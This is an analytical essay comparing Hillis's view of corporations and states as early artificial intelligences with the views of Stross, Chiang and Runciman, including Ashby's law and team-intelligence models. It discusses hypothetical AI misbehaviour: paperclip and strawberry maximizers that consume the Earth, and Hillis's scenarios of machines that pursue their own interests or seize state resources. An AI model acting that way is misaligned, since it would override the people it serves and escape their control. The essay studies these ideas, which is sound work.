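# Danny Hillis's claim that organizations were the first artificial intelligences, compared with the versions of Charles Stross, Ted Chiang and David Runciman

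## Hillis's argument that organizations were the first artificial intelligences

W. Daniel "Danny" Hillis is an American inventor and computer scientist. As a graduate student at MIT in the early 1980s, he designed the Connection Machine, a computer with 64,000 processors working in parallel. He founded Thinking Machines Corporation to build and sell it, and has since started several other technology companies.

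Hillis argues that organizations were the first artificial intelligences. An organization here is a lasting body of people who act under common rules, such as a corporation, a state, a church or a charity. People built organizations, which can do things no single person can, and in Hillis's view they pursue goals of their own. The writers Charles Stross and Ted Chiang and the political theorist David Runciman have made similar comparisons but drawn different conclusions about machines.

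The comparison uses three ideas from the debate over AI risk. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. Misalignment is a gap between the goals a system pursues and the goals of the people its makers meant it to serve. The usual illustration of the two together is the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Somebody builds an enormously capable AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and it pursues that goal until it has used up the entire Earth, people included. It does this without malice, because its goal leaves out everything else that people value and nobody can stop it.

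### From Wiener's machines to hybrid superintelligence

The idea predates Hillis. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), ended *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950, with a warning about machines, among which he included bureaus, vast laboratories, armies and corporations. He called these organizations "machines of flesh and blood". When an organization uses people as "cogs and levers and rods" and not as responsible human beings, he wrote, it matters little that they are flesh and blood. Whatever serves as an element in a machine "is in fact an element in the machine". Wiener thought that entrusting decisions to organizations was as risky as entrusting them to metal machines, unless people first learned to ask the right questions.

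Hillis made an early version of the argument in *I Think, Therefore AI* (2015), a short piece for the website Edge, which had asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. He observed that people have long been building "ambitious semi-autonomous constructions", such as governments, corporations and non-governmental organizations. Their designers meant them to serve the common good, but the designers were imperfect and the constructions developed goals of their own. He wrote that no intelligent chief executive believes the corporation efficiently benefits its shareholders, and that governments do not work relentlessly for their citizens. But he also pointed out that without organizations, people could not feed the seven billion then alive, or build a computer. He expected thinking machines to resemble organizations in these ways, "only more so".

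In 2015, Hillis treated organizations as a precedent for thinking machines. Four years later, he called them machine intelligences themselves. His chapter *The First Machine Intelligences*, published in the essay collection *Possible Minds* (Brockman, 2019), has Wiener's passage as its epigraph. Wiener called an organization a machine only if it used people as parts. Hillis drops that condition and adds technology. He notes that even the bureaus and armies of Wiener's day could not have operated without telephones, telegraphs, radios and tabulating machines, and that their successors depend on networks of computers and databases. He therefore calls them hybrid superintelligences, meaning that they consist of people and the information technology that coordinates them.

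Hillis put these hybrids into a longer history in *Emergences*, a talk at an Edge gathering that the website published in September 2019. The talk is about how simple things combine into more complicated ones: chemicals into living cells, cells into bodies, people into societies. Hillis sees a pattern in which the new whole at each level sooner or later moves its information processing into a separate part. Cells have DNA, animals have neurons, and societies have writing, legal systems and now computers. From then on, he thinks, most of the interesting change happens in that part. He admitted that he was hand-waving and hoped somebody would describe the pattern more precisely. He also applied it to AI. Most large-scale AI, he said, serves corporations and states, so people who fear runaway AIs should stop picturing them as separate from those organizations. He called them "the brains of these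 runaway things that are already hybrid AIs".

### The four claims

Taken together, the three texts make four claims.

1. Organizations act on goals of their own.
2. These goals drift from those of their makers and members.
3. Organizations outdo any individual in intelligence.
4. They are therefore an existing case of the feared superintelligence, and deserve attention first.

Hillis means claim 1 literally. When we talk about what China wants or what General Motors is trying to do, Hillis writes, "we are not speaking in metaphors". An organization's goals may be complicated and contradictory, as a person's are, but they are "true goals in the sense that they direct action". This is a low bar, since a thermostat's temperature setting also directs action, but it keeps consciousness out of the argument. In the talk, Hillis said that these early intelligences are probably not conscious. Claim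 1 does require that something other than the wishes of the people inside steers the organization. Hillis's chapter in Brockman's collection sensibly identifies this as the organization's policies, incentive structures, culture and habits of procedure, which stay in place as people come and go.

The chapter's main example for claim 2 is an oil company. Everyone who leads it and works in it may care about the environment, yet its incentives may still push it to compromise environmental safety to increase earnings. The example shows that an organization can behave badly even when its members are decent. But shareholders presumably bought their shares for the earnings, so the company is acting against what its staff want but perhaps not against what its owners want. Hillis means something stronger by an "emergent goal", which is an aim that directs what an organization does although no founder,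 owner or member chose it.

Hillis's talk offers a possible example of a goal that nobody chose. He said that nobody at Facebook decided to help conspiracy-theory groups flourish, but the company's business model produced that result anyway. It is less clear that this result was a goal, since on Hillis's account it was a by-product of Facebook's pursuit of something else. The political scientist Robert Axelrod gave a better example in the discussion afterwards. A small restaurant aims to make money for its owners and to survive. A huge chain, Axelrod said, will also try to control the regulations it works under and the tastes of its customers, an aim he thought tends to come with size. Even here, a shareholder could reply that controlling the regulator is a welcome means to profit.

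Hillis's cautious wording of 2015, that an organization's goals are "never exactly aligned" with the intentions of its designers, is easy to accept for anyone who has worked in a large office. Likening organizations to the paperclip maximizer is a much stronger claim, and his examples only partly support it.

To support claim 3, Hillis says organizations can know and sense more than individuals, make more complicated analyses and plans, and command far greater resources and power. Resources and power are not intelligence, though they are easy to mistake for it. In the talk, Hillis was more guarded. He said these entities are much more powerful than people in some dimensions and much weaker in others, and "may be very dumb" in some ways. By that account, organizations do not meet the strict definition of superintelligence, which requires outdoing the best humans at nearly everything. Hillis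 uses the word for anything that outdoes individuals in some ways that matter. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025) quotes the economist Glen Weyl as saying, similarly, that superintelligence is "already all around us" in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures.

Claim 4 is the conclusion Hillis wants to reach. He told the Edge gathering that people spend too much time on hypothetical cases when they could look at actual ones, and that anyone who knows how to write rules for superintelligent machines might try writing them for corporations first. But the other three claims could be true without claim 4 being true. Organizations could have goals of their own, drift from their makers' intentions and plan better than any individual, and still be a poor guide to a machine that is superintelligent in the strict sense.

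### Whose goals the machines will serve

If AI supplies the brains of organizations, it matters a good deal which organizations get them. Hillis's chapter in Brockman's collection has four scenarios.

In the first scenario, each state controls its own machine intelligences, and American and Chinese systems compete for resources on their governments' behalf. The machines might also influence those governments and gain a larger share of the state's resources for themselves. Hillis found this plausible but thought the world was on another course, because corporations owned the most powerful and fastest-improving AI. In the second scenario, companies build machine intelligences whose goals match their own. If they succeed, states come to depend on them, and the balance of power between states and corporations reverses.

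In the third scenario, which Hillis thinks people fear most, the machines act in their own interest and serve neither people nor organizations. He suggests that individual humans might be minor annoyances to such a machine, "like ants at a picnic", while corporations, organized religions and states could be real threats, so it would mostly compete with them. It might already exist and be too alien for anyone to notice. In the fourth scenario, machine intelligences work for humanity as a whole and give individuals the processing power and knowledge that only corporations and states now have. Hillis calls this prospect "both exciting and plausible" because, he argues, people have some choice in what they build.

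The corporate scenario is the uncomfortable one because nothing malfunctions in it. The engineers solve the alignment problem, in the sense that the machine faithfully pursues its owner's goals, and the corporation gets better at pursuing whatever it was pursuing before. If claim 2 is right, and those goals have already drifted from what people want, a well-aligned machine makes the drift worse. In 2015 Hillis called putting human values into thinking machines the most important design problem of all time, and by 2019 he was also asking who would put them there.

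In the talk, Hillis said that before information technology, corporations became less efficient as they grew and could barely hold together. Later they could fill skyscrapers with people whose whole job was to telephone colleagues. Computers do that work better, and they also enforce the rules. In the chapter, Hillis had allowed that an employee may break company policy out of kindness and so have a "humanizing" influence. In the talk, he said this is getting harder because the policy is now built into the software, and the clerk cannot solve the customer's problem. He also said that successful corporations invest their resources in better computers and AI, which bring in more resources.

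### What Ashby's law does and does not prove

In the talk, Hillis used the law of requisite variety to explain why owners and leaders do not simply steer an organization back when it drifts. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proved this theorem in the 1950s.

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, sets it up as a game on a table. One player, the source of disturbance, picks a row. The other player, the regulator, sees which row it is and picks a column. The cell where row and column meet is the outcome. Ashby assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so a regulator who always gives the same response gets a different outcome for every disturbance. The law then sets a floor:

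number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

The proof is short. An outcome can appear at most once in each column, so with two columns it can cover at most two rows. Take eight disturbances and two responses:

| Disturbance | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **A** | E |
| 2 | E | **A** |
| 3 | **B** | F |
| 4 | F | **B** |
| 5 | **C** | G |
| 6 | G | **C** |
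| 7 | **D** | H |
| 8 | H | **D** |

A regulator who always gives response 1 gets eight different outcomes, while one who plays the cells in bold gets four (A, B, C and D). Three outcomes are impossible because they could cover only six of the eight rows. To force a single outcome, the regulator would need eight responses. In this game, only variety in the responses can reduce variety in the outcomes, or in Ashby's phrase, "variety can destroy variety". Ashby also writes the law with logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. In bits, the disturbances have a variety of 3 and the responses have 1, so at least 2 remain in the outcomes.

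Hillis said the law requires a controller to have as many states as the thing it controls. He argued that corporations and nation-states are vastly more complicated than a person, so individuals "by definition" cannot control them. He cited heads of state, who are frustrated that everyone imagines they can just fix things.

This is too quick, partly because of the assumption about columns. Outside the simplified version of the game, many different disturbances can lead to the same outcome without any help from the regulator. Ashby gives a table with five disturbances and four responses in which the regulator can force one particular outcome every time, although the simple formula would demand at least two outcomes. Two of the four responses are enough, because one of them produces the desired outcome against four of the five disturbances. Ashby's more general version of the law allows for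 such repetition, which lowers the minimum number of outcomes. In *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an encyclopedia entry on Principia Cybernetica Web, Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn call this effect buffering and warn that the popular version, in which the controller must match the variety of whatever disturbs it, "does not hold in general". Their counterexample is a bacterium, which finds food and avoids poisons in a very complicated environment with only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement.

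Corporations have plenty of buffering. For example, an owner who wants to close a factory does not need a separate instruction for every way the staff might react.

The other reason is that a controller rarely needs to determine the outcome exactly. Ashby's regulator succeeds if the result falls within an acceptable range. If outcomes A to D in the table are acceptable and E to H are disasters, two responses are enough to prevent disaster under all eight disturbances. Hillis allows for this in his chapter in Brockman's collection. He says that a controller must be as complex as the system it controls in order to control it "completely", but that it need model only the states that matter for its own goals. He illustrates cybernetics with a helmsman, who keeps the ship on course although he cannot control the wind or the waves.

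The law shows that nobody can control everything a corporation does, but people may still be able to control the things they care about. Whether they can depends on how many such things there are and how many responses people have. A board that wants many things but can adjust only the chief executive's pay will probably not get them all. A state can respond in more ways, through inspectors, courts and a tax office, and nothing in this law requires the controller to be a single person. The law also doesn't support claim 1, since a storm is too complicated to control but has no goals.

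Another of Hillis's remarks about control may be more promising. He said that an organization's emergent goals tend to treat the influence of shareholders and leaders as noise. In Ashby's terms, the corporation, rather than the shareholder, is then the regulator, and the shareholder's instructions are among the disturbances it cancels. If organizations behave this way, that would explain why drift persists even when the people at the top want to correct it. But this is an empirical claim about corporations, so no theorem can establish it.

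### The debate after the talk

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, asked the sharpest questions. She did not dispute that corporations and states are something like superhuman agents, and said Runciman had made exactly this argument and traced such agents to industrialization. She objected that the experiment of living with such agents had therefore already been run, and had gone rather well. People became healthier, had fewer accidents and, on average, got more of what they wanted. It could have turned out otherwise, and some people lost by it, but she saw no reason in principle why the goals of corporations had to be misaligned with those of individuals.

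Hillis replied that the issue was the balance of power, which technology was shifting. Google can set a policy and check that everybody follows it, which the East India Company could not do. Gopnik answered that this was the purpose of the factories the potter Josiah Wedgwood was running in 1780. She thought the years between 1730 and 1850 were a better candidate for a tipping point. Until the telegraph, no message had travelled faster than a fast horse.

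Hillis then realized that they differed over the word "now", which he used for a period that includes the railways and the telegraph. He saw all of it as a single transition from one level of organization to the next, during which people built an apparatus that passes symbols and policies around in ways no human mind can follow. Computers and AI continue the same trend.

The reply is consistent with his story of emergence, but it creates a difficulty for him. If the transition began with the telegraph, most of the health gains Gopnik had in mind happened during it, and its record so far is good. Hillis more or less agreed. He asked whether a single cell is better off as part of a body it cannot perceive, called it "a mixed bag" and said that cells generally are better off. In that sense, he said, he was optimistic. A little later he added that the cells had to give up reproducing and delegate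 it.

Gopnik's evidence has limits too. The physicist Seth Lloyd objected that between 1730 and 1850 life expectancy, nutrition and height all fell for the average person in England, as people left the countryside for ninety-hour weeks in factories. In Brockman's collection, the biologist Venki Ramakrishnan writes that the first industrial revolution took almost a century to leave most people better off. An average over two hundred years can hide the harm to people who lived through the first hundred. Rising welfare also does not prove that organizations shared people's goals. Hillis gave another good explanation in his own chapter, though he did not raise it in the debate. Organizations cannot function without people, so they have to keep them cooperative. If that need made industrialization turn out well, the benefits may not last as organizations hand more work to machines and need fewer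 people.

Tom Griffiths, who studies computation and cognition at Princeton, gave Gopnik a different answer. He had already brought up the paperclip maximizer and compared Facebook's feed algorithm to it, crediting the comparison to the technology critic Tristan Harris. The algorithm captures human attention, and Facebook spends the money this earns on getting better at capturing it. Gopnik thought the worry about attention was highly exaggerated. She said that people who had only just learned to read would have found a street full of billboards unbearable, but practised readers take in print without effort.

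Griffiths then made a point that holds whoever is right about Facebook. Technology companies like to say that they do what businesses have always done, only better. Even if that is true, doing it better can be the problem, because a company that pursues an objective badly never gets far enough to expose the objective's flaws. Griffiths compared this to regularization in machine learning, where engineers deliberately keep a system from fitting its target too closely, because a system that fits too closely goes wrong in ways the target did not reveal. On this view, incompetence has made companies safer. Wedgwood and Google could have had the same goal, and its harm might show only when Google pursues it.

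This is a better defence of Hillis's worry than his own, because it doesn't depend on a tipping point or a new kind of agent. But it fits poorly with claim 4. If harms appear only once a system optimizes well enough, then organizations, which optimize rather badly, may never have caused the worst harms that a superintelligent machine could.

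## How Stross, Chiang and Runciman make the comparison

Stross, Chiang and Runciman all compared corporations with artificial intelligence in December 2017, after Hillis's short piece for Edge and before his longer versions. Runciman spoke at a machine-learning conference in California, Chiang published an essay, and Stross gave a talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig. None of them relies on Hillis's claim 3, that organizations are more intelligent than any individual. Stross traces the danger to competition between companies and Chiang traces it to the values of capitalism, while Runciman is more worried about power.

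### Corporations as slow AIs

In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, the British science-fiction writer Charles Stross told his audience to look at history and forget the singularity, the idea that self-improving AI will soon change human life beyond recognition. Stross, who has written novels about the singularity, said that people had already developed artificial intelligence sometime between 1553 and 1844, in the form of the "very old, very slow" AIs we call corporations.

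The later date is when Britain passed the Joint Stock Companies Act. The act let anyone register a company for a fee, whereas founding one had previously required a royal charter or an act of Parliament. Once registered, the company became a separate legal person. Later laws limited how much shareholders could lose if it failed. Stross read out a definition by Stewart Kyd, who wrote the first English treatise on corporate law in the late eighteenth century. Kyd defined a corporation as a collection of individuals with "perpetual succession under an artificial form", whose powers depend on its design. Stross asked his audience whether that sounded like a piece of software.

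When a listener asked whether he meant this literally, Stross said "almost literally" and brought up the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows rules for turning Chinese questions into Chinese answers. Searle wanted to show that a computer following rules understands nothing. Stross used the room for the opposite purpose, saying that a corporation is a group of people in a box and that it makes little difference whether people or software follow the rules inside. At best this shows that a corporation processes information as a program does, not that it has goals.

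Stross used competition to explain corporations' goals. Every corporation has an overt goal, such as making electric cars or beer, and all of them share the implicit goal of bringing in revenue. If one fails to do so, it goes bankrupt or a bigger one takes it over. He called Elon Musk's car company Tesla a battery maximizer and his rocket company SpaceX a maximizer of payloads in orbit. He said both companies' underlying goal is to maximize the return to shareholders, even if they "cook the planet the shareholders have to live on". People can change what a corporation aims at, but one that stops seeking revenue will not last long, so that goal persists whoever is in charge. Hillis's account gave no reason for a goal to persist in this way.

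The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers had already published an academic version of this idea. In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), he argued that corporations meet a leading AI textbook's definition of an intelligent agent, and that selection among them produces a drive to survive. That drive can conflict with the owners' interests. If all the shareholders cashed out, they would threaten the corporation's existence, so it has to persuade them to leave their money in.

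Stross's longest example is the car. Mass motoring needs filling stations and fuel pipelines, and therefore access to land with oil under it, which Stross said leads to a permanent army in Iraq and a dictatorship in Saudi Arabia. At home it brings laws on jaywalking and drink-driving, and town planning that suits cars better than pedestrians. Suburbs spread, which hurts buses and trams because they work best in dense cities. Car companies pay lobbyists to get the laws they want, and bribe officials when they can get away with it. When Britain closed many of its railway branch lines in the 1960s, road building and car sales surged. Stross said the transport minister responsible, Ernest Marples, made a fortune in those years from shares in motorway builders, and implied through heavy irony that this was connected to the closures.

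Stross conceded that the car industry alone is not a pure paperclip maximizer. But he saw the outline of a "paperclip-maximizing ecosystem" in the car industry together with the oil companies, road builders and accident insurers. He said this ecosystem kills about 1.25 million people a year on the roads as a side effect of maximizing new car sales.

This concession weakens Stross's comparison more than he acknowledges, because an ecosystem of industries has no common rules or board and so is not an organization. The example shows that many companies chasing revenue can together produce something that none of them planned. It doesn't show that any one of them is a maximizer, and Stross said that real corporations have several agendas, including the wishes of whoever is in charge. His story also leaves out the people who wanted cars.

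Some of Stross's conclusions about machines rest only on their likeness to corporations. For example, corporations have often got the better of regulators, so he expected faster AIs to do so more easily. His better argument, which doesn't depend on this likeness, was that corporations build AI and pass their goals on to it. His example was the decision, around 1995, to pay for the web with advertising. Advertisers want attention, but a week has only 168 hours, so they have to learn what interests each person and target that. Facebook, Twitter and Google therefore tuned what they show people to hold their attention, which threats and horrors do as well as pleasant things.

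The writer Cory Doctorow, who covered the talk for Boing Boing, thought Stross had blamed the wrong thing. Doctorow argued that if readers had paid a tiny sum for each page instead, the same companies would have optimized for getting those payments. His view fits Stross's theory better than Stross's own example does, because in that theory the trouble comes from pursuing revenue of any kind.

Stross accepted claims 1 and 2 and agreed with Hillis that people already live with something like the machine they fear. But he saw little evidence that human-like, self-directed AI was coming soon. He expected corporations to have "self-optimizing tools that defy human comprehension". His last scenario was an app that trains its users to obey it and then rewards them for mob violence. Its developer was just a paperclip maximizer "doing what it does", not a hostile state or an extremist group.

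### Machines without insight

Chiang (2017), an American science-fiction writer, began his BuzzFeed News essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* with Elon Musk's story about an AI tasked with picking strawberries. As the AI redesigns itself to pick more of them, it decides to destroy civilization and cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang asked why so many technologists find this believable, and suggested it may be because they are used to companies that behave the same way.

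According to Chiang, the strawberry picker lacks insight. Psychologists use the word for recognizing one's own condition, as when people with a mental illness know that they are ill. Chiang extends it to the ability to ask whether what one is doing is really a good idea. He used to find it odd that these imaginary AIs could solve problems beyond any human but could not do this. Then he realized that corporations, which already surround us, are machines without insight. The people in charge of a corporation presumably have insight, but capitalism does not reward them for using it and requires them to replace their own judgment of what is good with "whatever the market decides". One of his examples is Uber, which wanted more drivers with new cars. It persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans, then deducted the payments from their earnings.

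Hillis's oil company might employ nobody who wants to harm the environment, whereas Chiang's founders share their companies' goals. Chiang thinks billionaires such as Musk and Bill Gates assume that a superintelligent AI would stop at nothing because they approached business that way themselves. He says that corporations "don't operate autonomously", so he accepts claim 1 only loosely. He describes a misalignment between corporations and the public, but claim 2 is about corporations and their makers. Claim 3 doesn't fit his argument, because he thinks corporations lack the ability he considers the best test of human-level thinking.

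Chiang's conclusion about machines is the most dismissive of the three. He writes that Silicon Valley has "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He considers whether technology companies might be spreading the fear deliberately to distract people from their own conduct, but rejects this because Mark Zuckerberg, who would have gained from such a distraction, was relaxed about AI. He says the fears are probably genuine, but that doesn't mean they reflect a real threat. He was far more concerned that it had become almost impossible to run a business online without Google.

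### Whether the likeness makes machines harmless

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, answered Chiang in January 2018 in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, on Slate Star Codex. He agreed that corporations and future superintelligences are alike, since both are optimizers that are not human and both could know what people value without caring about it. Facebook's employees, for example, know that people enjoy meeting their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Alexander objected to concluding from this likeness that superintelligence would be harmless. He argued that fusion power plants would resemble stars in many ways, yet nobody concludes from the resemblance that fusion power will never exist.

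Alexander also distrusted Chiang's diagnosis, which amounts to projection, or seeing one's own traits in others. He had met amateur therapists who told a patient that her fears about her husband were really about herself, and who were shocked when the husband turned out to be abusing the children. Such an explanation is easy to invent for anything, and Alexander made one up for black holes, which physicists supposedly imagined because their own departments take everyone else's resources.

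In any case, the diagnosis was of the wrong people, because the worry did not start with the tycoons. On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander traces it to Bostrom at Oxford and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who Alexander thought was living in Chicago at the time. The philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking also endorsed it before the tycoons did.

Some readers replied under the post that Chiang was writing about capitalism and used AI only as a way to discuss it. That is true of most of the essay, but he also denies that the threat is real, and his other reasons are weak. One is that superintelligence is such a vague notion that we might as well imagine a benevolent genie, but vagueness is no more a reason for reassurance than for alarm. The other is that the best game-playing AI of 2017 was no help in a kitchen, which is little evidence about later systems. Alexander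 is right about the inference. If Musk is projecting, his alarm is poor evidence of danger, but that doesn't weaken Bostrom's arguments.

Chiang's example also weakens his argument. He says a superintelligent AI ought to realize that covering the planet in strawberry fields is in nobody's interest. But the corporations he describes are full of people who could realize such things, and they carry on because nothing rewards them for stopping. If a corporation can contain that insight and not act on it, a machine presumably can too.

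Little of this applies to Stross or Hillis, and Alexander's post mentions neither of them. One reader called Stross's talk "the same half-baked simile". Another replied that Stross used the comparison to work out how computers would behave, and did not call the fear of AI absurd. Hillis also thinks runaway machines may come one day, but wants people to deal with corporations first. Alexander's passing remark that the comparison can be taken too far does apply to both men, since they use corporations as a guide to machines.

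Stross did make Chiang's mistake in another part of his talk. He dismissed the singularity partly because its story resembles Christianity, with its own versions of original sin and Satan. He said that if it looks like a religion, "it's probably a religion", but people can believe something in a religious way and still be right about it.

### Power without intelligence

Runciman's version changed between 2017 and 2023. He gave a talk, *States, corporations, thinking machines* (2017), at a symposium on kinds of intelligence at NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference. The following month he wrote about it in the London Review of Books, where he called corporations "another form of artificial thinking machine". Information goes into them, and decisions come out that cannot be reduced to what individuals put in. Uber carried on after its founder, Travis Kalanick, left. Runciman admitted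 that we don't really know whether corporations think, but he called them the biggest threat to our collective survival for now.

In *The Handover*, Runciman (2023) classes states and corporations as artificial agents, meaning human-made things that can act in the world in their own right, whether or not they can think. He separates thinking from acting. A thermostat acts without thinking, while a group of mathematicians can solve a problem together without doing anything in the world.

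The idea comes from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who opened *Leviathan* (1651) by comparing the state to an automaton, a machine that moves itself by springs and wheels as a watch does. Hobbes called the state an "artificial man", made by people for their own protection and larger and stronger than they are. The book's frontispiece shows it as a giant made of little people. Runciman is careful not to take the comparison too far, because nobody can touch a state as they can touch a watch, and he suggests that an algorithm might be a closer match.

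The historian of science George Dyson went further and read Hobbes's state as something like a brain, with its thinking spread across many people. Runciman disagrees. Hobbes never said that the state had an intelligence of its own, and he believed that groups tended to be stupider than their members. He wanted a machine that would work even with a fool in charge, which was sensible at a time when monarchs were often inbred. "The state is no smarter than the rest of us," Runciman writes. He says it has "superagency", meaning that it makes decisions much as people do, but with consequences on a superhuman scale.

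This contradicts claim 3, at least for Hobbes's state. It also puts Runciman at odds with Hillis, who opened his 2019 talk by saying his perspective was closest to Dyson's. Gopnik told Hillis that Runciman had made exactly the same argument. That is more accurate for Runciman's 2017 version, which she may well have heard, since she spoke at the same conference. Even in the book, Runciman allows that groups can know things that individuals don't. He leaves open whether an organization has a mind, a will or just "a big, clunking fist".

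Runciman explained where he thinks the harm comes from in an interview with the journalist Helen Lewis, *Lewis-Runciman transcript* (Lewis and Runciman, 2023). He said that the nuclear button, which people usually imagine a madman pressing, works only because states have built an enormous bureaucracy behind it. If killer robots ever come for us, he added, it will be because "we lost control of the political and economic machines that organize our world".

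A leader with a terrible aim and a state that carries it out are enough to cause this kind of harm, without any emergent goal. Runciman's version therefore depends much less on claims 1 and 2 than Hillis's does. He also views impersonal institutions more favorably than the others do. In the same interview he called personal politics "inefficient and corrupt and dangerous", and said that we are lucky to live in societies organized by states and corporations.

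In Runciman's account, modern states and corporations are robot-like because people can copy them. Rome was very powerful and lasted longer than any state that exists today, but political systems were then very hard to transplant. The modern blueprint works in very different circumstances. He writes that Denmark and South Korea must have something in common to both be so prosperous, since they share few other attributes.

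As states and corporations spread, economies that had hardly grown for millennia began to grow rapidly, and life expectancy more than doubled. Runciman calls this "the First Singularity". A second one, brought about by AI, would take place in a world still dominated by these first machines, whose power made AI possible. He concludes that our fate depends on how AI interacts with states and corporations. The precedent holds only if organizations caused the change, but Runciman says only that modern ones "facilitated" it, so science, industry and luck could explain much of it.

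### Who handed over what

The title *The Handover* implies that people gave up control voluntarily. Oliver Eagleton, an editor at the New Left Review, attacked this in the New Statesman (2023), writing that it was "not a handover, but a smash-and-grab". He asked whether Runciman's "we" includes the millions of Indians who died as a result of British colonialism, or the Native Americans whom European settlers massacred.

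Runciman's introduction lists colonial exploitation among the horrors that states and corporations cause "when they go wrong". Eagleton argues that nothing had gone wrong for the class that the state served, which wanted new markets and cheap labour. If he is right, the state raises the same difficulty as Hillis's oil company and its shareholders, since an organization that does what its masters want gives us no evidence that it has goals of its own.

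Eagleton's other main objection is that Runciman never properly defines "artificial" and uses it as though it meant "collective". Any organized group then counts as inhuman by definition, and its likeness to AI follows from the choice of word. Runciman does mention the old description of automata as "made not born", but people also made the Roman Republic, which he insists was not a robot. So he has to rely on replicability, which is also questioned in the New Statesman review. Eagleton writes that feudalism also spread across much of the globe, and that to understand the British and Bolivian states we have to study the colonialism, conflict and revolution that formed them. Replicability fits corporations better, because after the 1844 act that Stross described, founding one took little more than a registration and a fee.

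### The four versions compared

The numbers in the table refer to Hillis's claims that organizations have goals of their own (1), drift (2), are more intelligent than any individual (3), and are an existing superintelligence that deserves attention first (4).

| Author | What an organization is | Where the harm comes from | Claims accepted | Conclusion about machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillis | A hybrid superintelligence | Policies, incentives and habits that outlast the people | All four | AI is becoming the brain of organizations |
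| Stross | A slow AI (corporations only) | Competition for revenue | 1 and 2; 4 without the superintelligence | AI inherits the goals of the corporations that build it |
| Chiang | A machine without insight (corporations only) | Capitalism, and founders who share its values | 1 loosely; from 4, only that corporations deserve attention first | The fear of superintelligent AI is a picture of capitalism |
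| Runciman | An artificial agent | Great power that people fail to control | 1 in part; rejects 3 for the state | The outcome depends on how AI interacts with states and corporations |

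## Whether a corporation is anything like a superintelligent machine

Whether organizations are more intelligent than any individual depends on the task. Hillis claims that they are, and Runciman denies it of the state. The most detailed comparison is *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an undated page on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky probably wrote the page, which goes through the abilities of a superintelligence to see which of them corporations have.

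### Work that divides and work that does not

Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. The job divides into parts such as wings, engines and wiring, and thousands of people can work on them at once. Arbital accepts that corporations are strongly superhuman at tasks like this.

The work of playing Go can't be divided among many people. Arbital gives the example of a corporation the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010, when the best players were still human. It could let its strongest player play, but the other employees would add little and the world champion would win. There was a real test in chess in 1999, when Garry Kasparov played and beat a crowd of internet users who voted on each move. The crowd is a poor stand-in for a company, because a company has someone in charge, but the company's play would then depend on how good that person was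 at chess.

According to Arbital, corporate strategy is more like Go than like airliner design, so corporations are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee. It also says that an outsider can often see a better plan than the company's own. Arbital offers little evidence beyond the observation that share prices often fall after a company does something stupid, which suggests that investors saw the mistake when the board did not.

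AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI risk, reaches a similar conclusion using Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality). Corporations come closest to the collective kind, although Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any present human group. Corporations also lack superhuman quality of thought. Ten thousand average physicists working together, for example, would probably have failed to invent Einstein's theory of general relativity.

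Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, object to using the individual as the standard of comparison, because human intelligence is already collective. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy. They write that the accounting system was "functionally more intelligent than he was". This supports claim 3, but only for work that can be divided up, as grain accounting easily can.

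### A team that keeps its best idea

Even when a task does not divide, a team can ask everyone for an idea and use the best one. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, built a simple model of how much this helps. The quality of one person's idea is a random number from a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120. Each member of the team has one idea, independently of the others. The expected quality of the best is then:

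expected best of n ideas = 100 + 20 × m(n)

Here m(n) is the average value of the largest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For two people it is 1/√π, or about 0.56, so the better of their two ideas scores 111 on average.

| People | Expected quality of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 8 billion | 228 |

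Miles gives lower figures in the video, such as 135 for a thousand people, but they do not fit the standard deviation he states.

m(n) grows very slowly because it can never exceed √(2 ln n). The first hundred people raise the score by 50 points, and the next nine hundred raise it by only 15. One person working alone would reach 165 about once in 1,700 attempts, so the team of a thousand is superhuman in a real sense. But its best idea is always one that some member was able to have. A machine whose average idea scored 170 would beat all thousand of them more often than not.

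The model also overestimates the team's best idea. Colleagues have usually had similar training and read the same reports, so their ideas resemble each other. If half the variance in quality is common to the whole team, the expected best of a thousand ideas drops to 146, which is lower than the expected best from a hundred independent people.

The team also has to recognize its best idea. If the managers' ratings have a correlation of only 0.5 with true quality, the idea they pick from a thousand will score 132 on average, about the same as a perfect judge's pick from ten people's ideas. Miles's example is move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A commentator thought it was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. Miles argues that a corporation of Go players would have rejected the move even if somebody had suggested it. Companies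 can sometimes test an idea instead of judging it, but Miles points out that testing a rocket by launching it is expensive.

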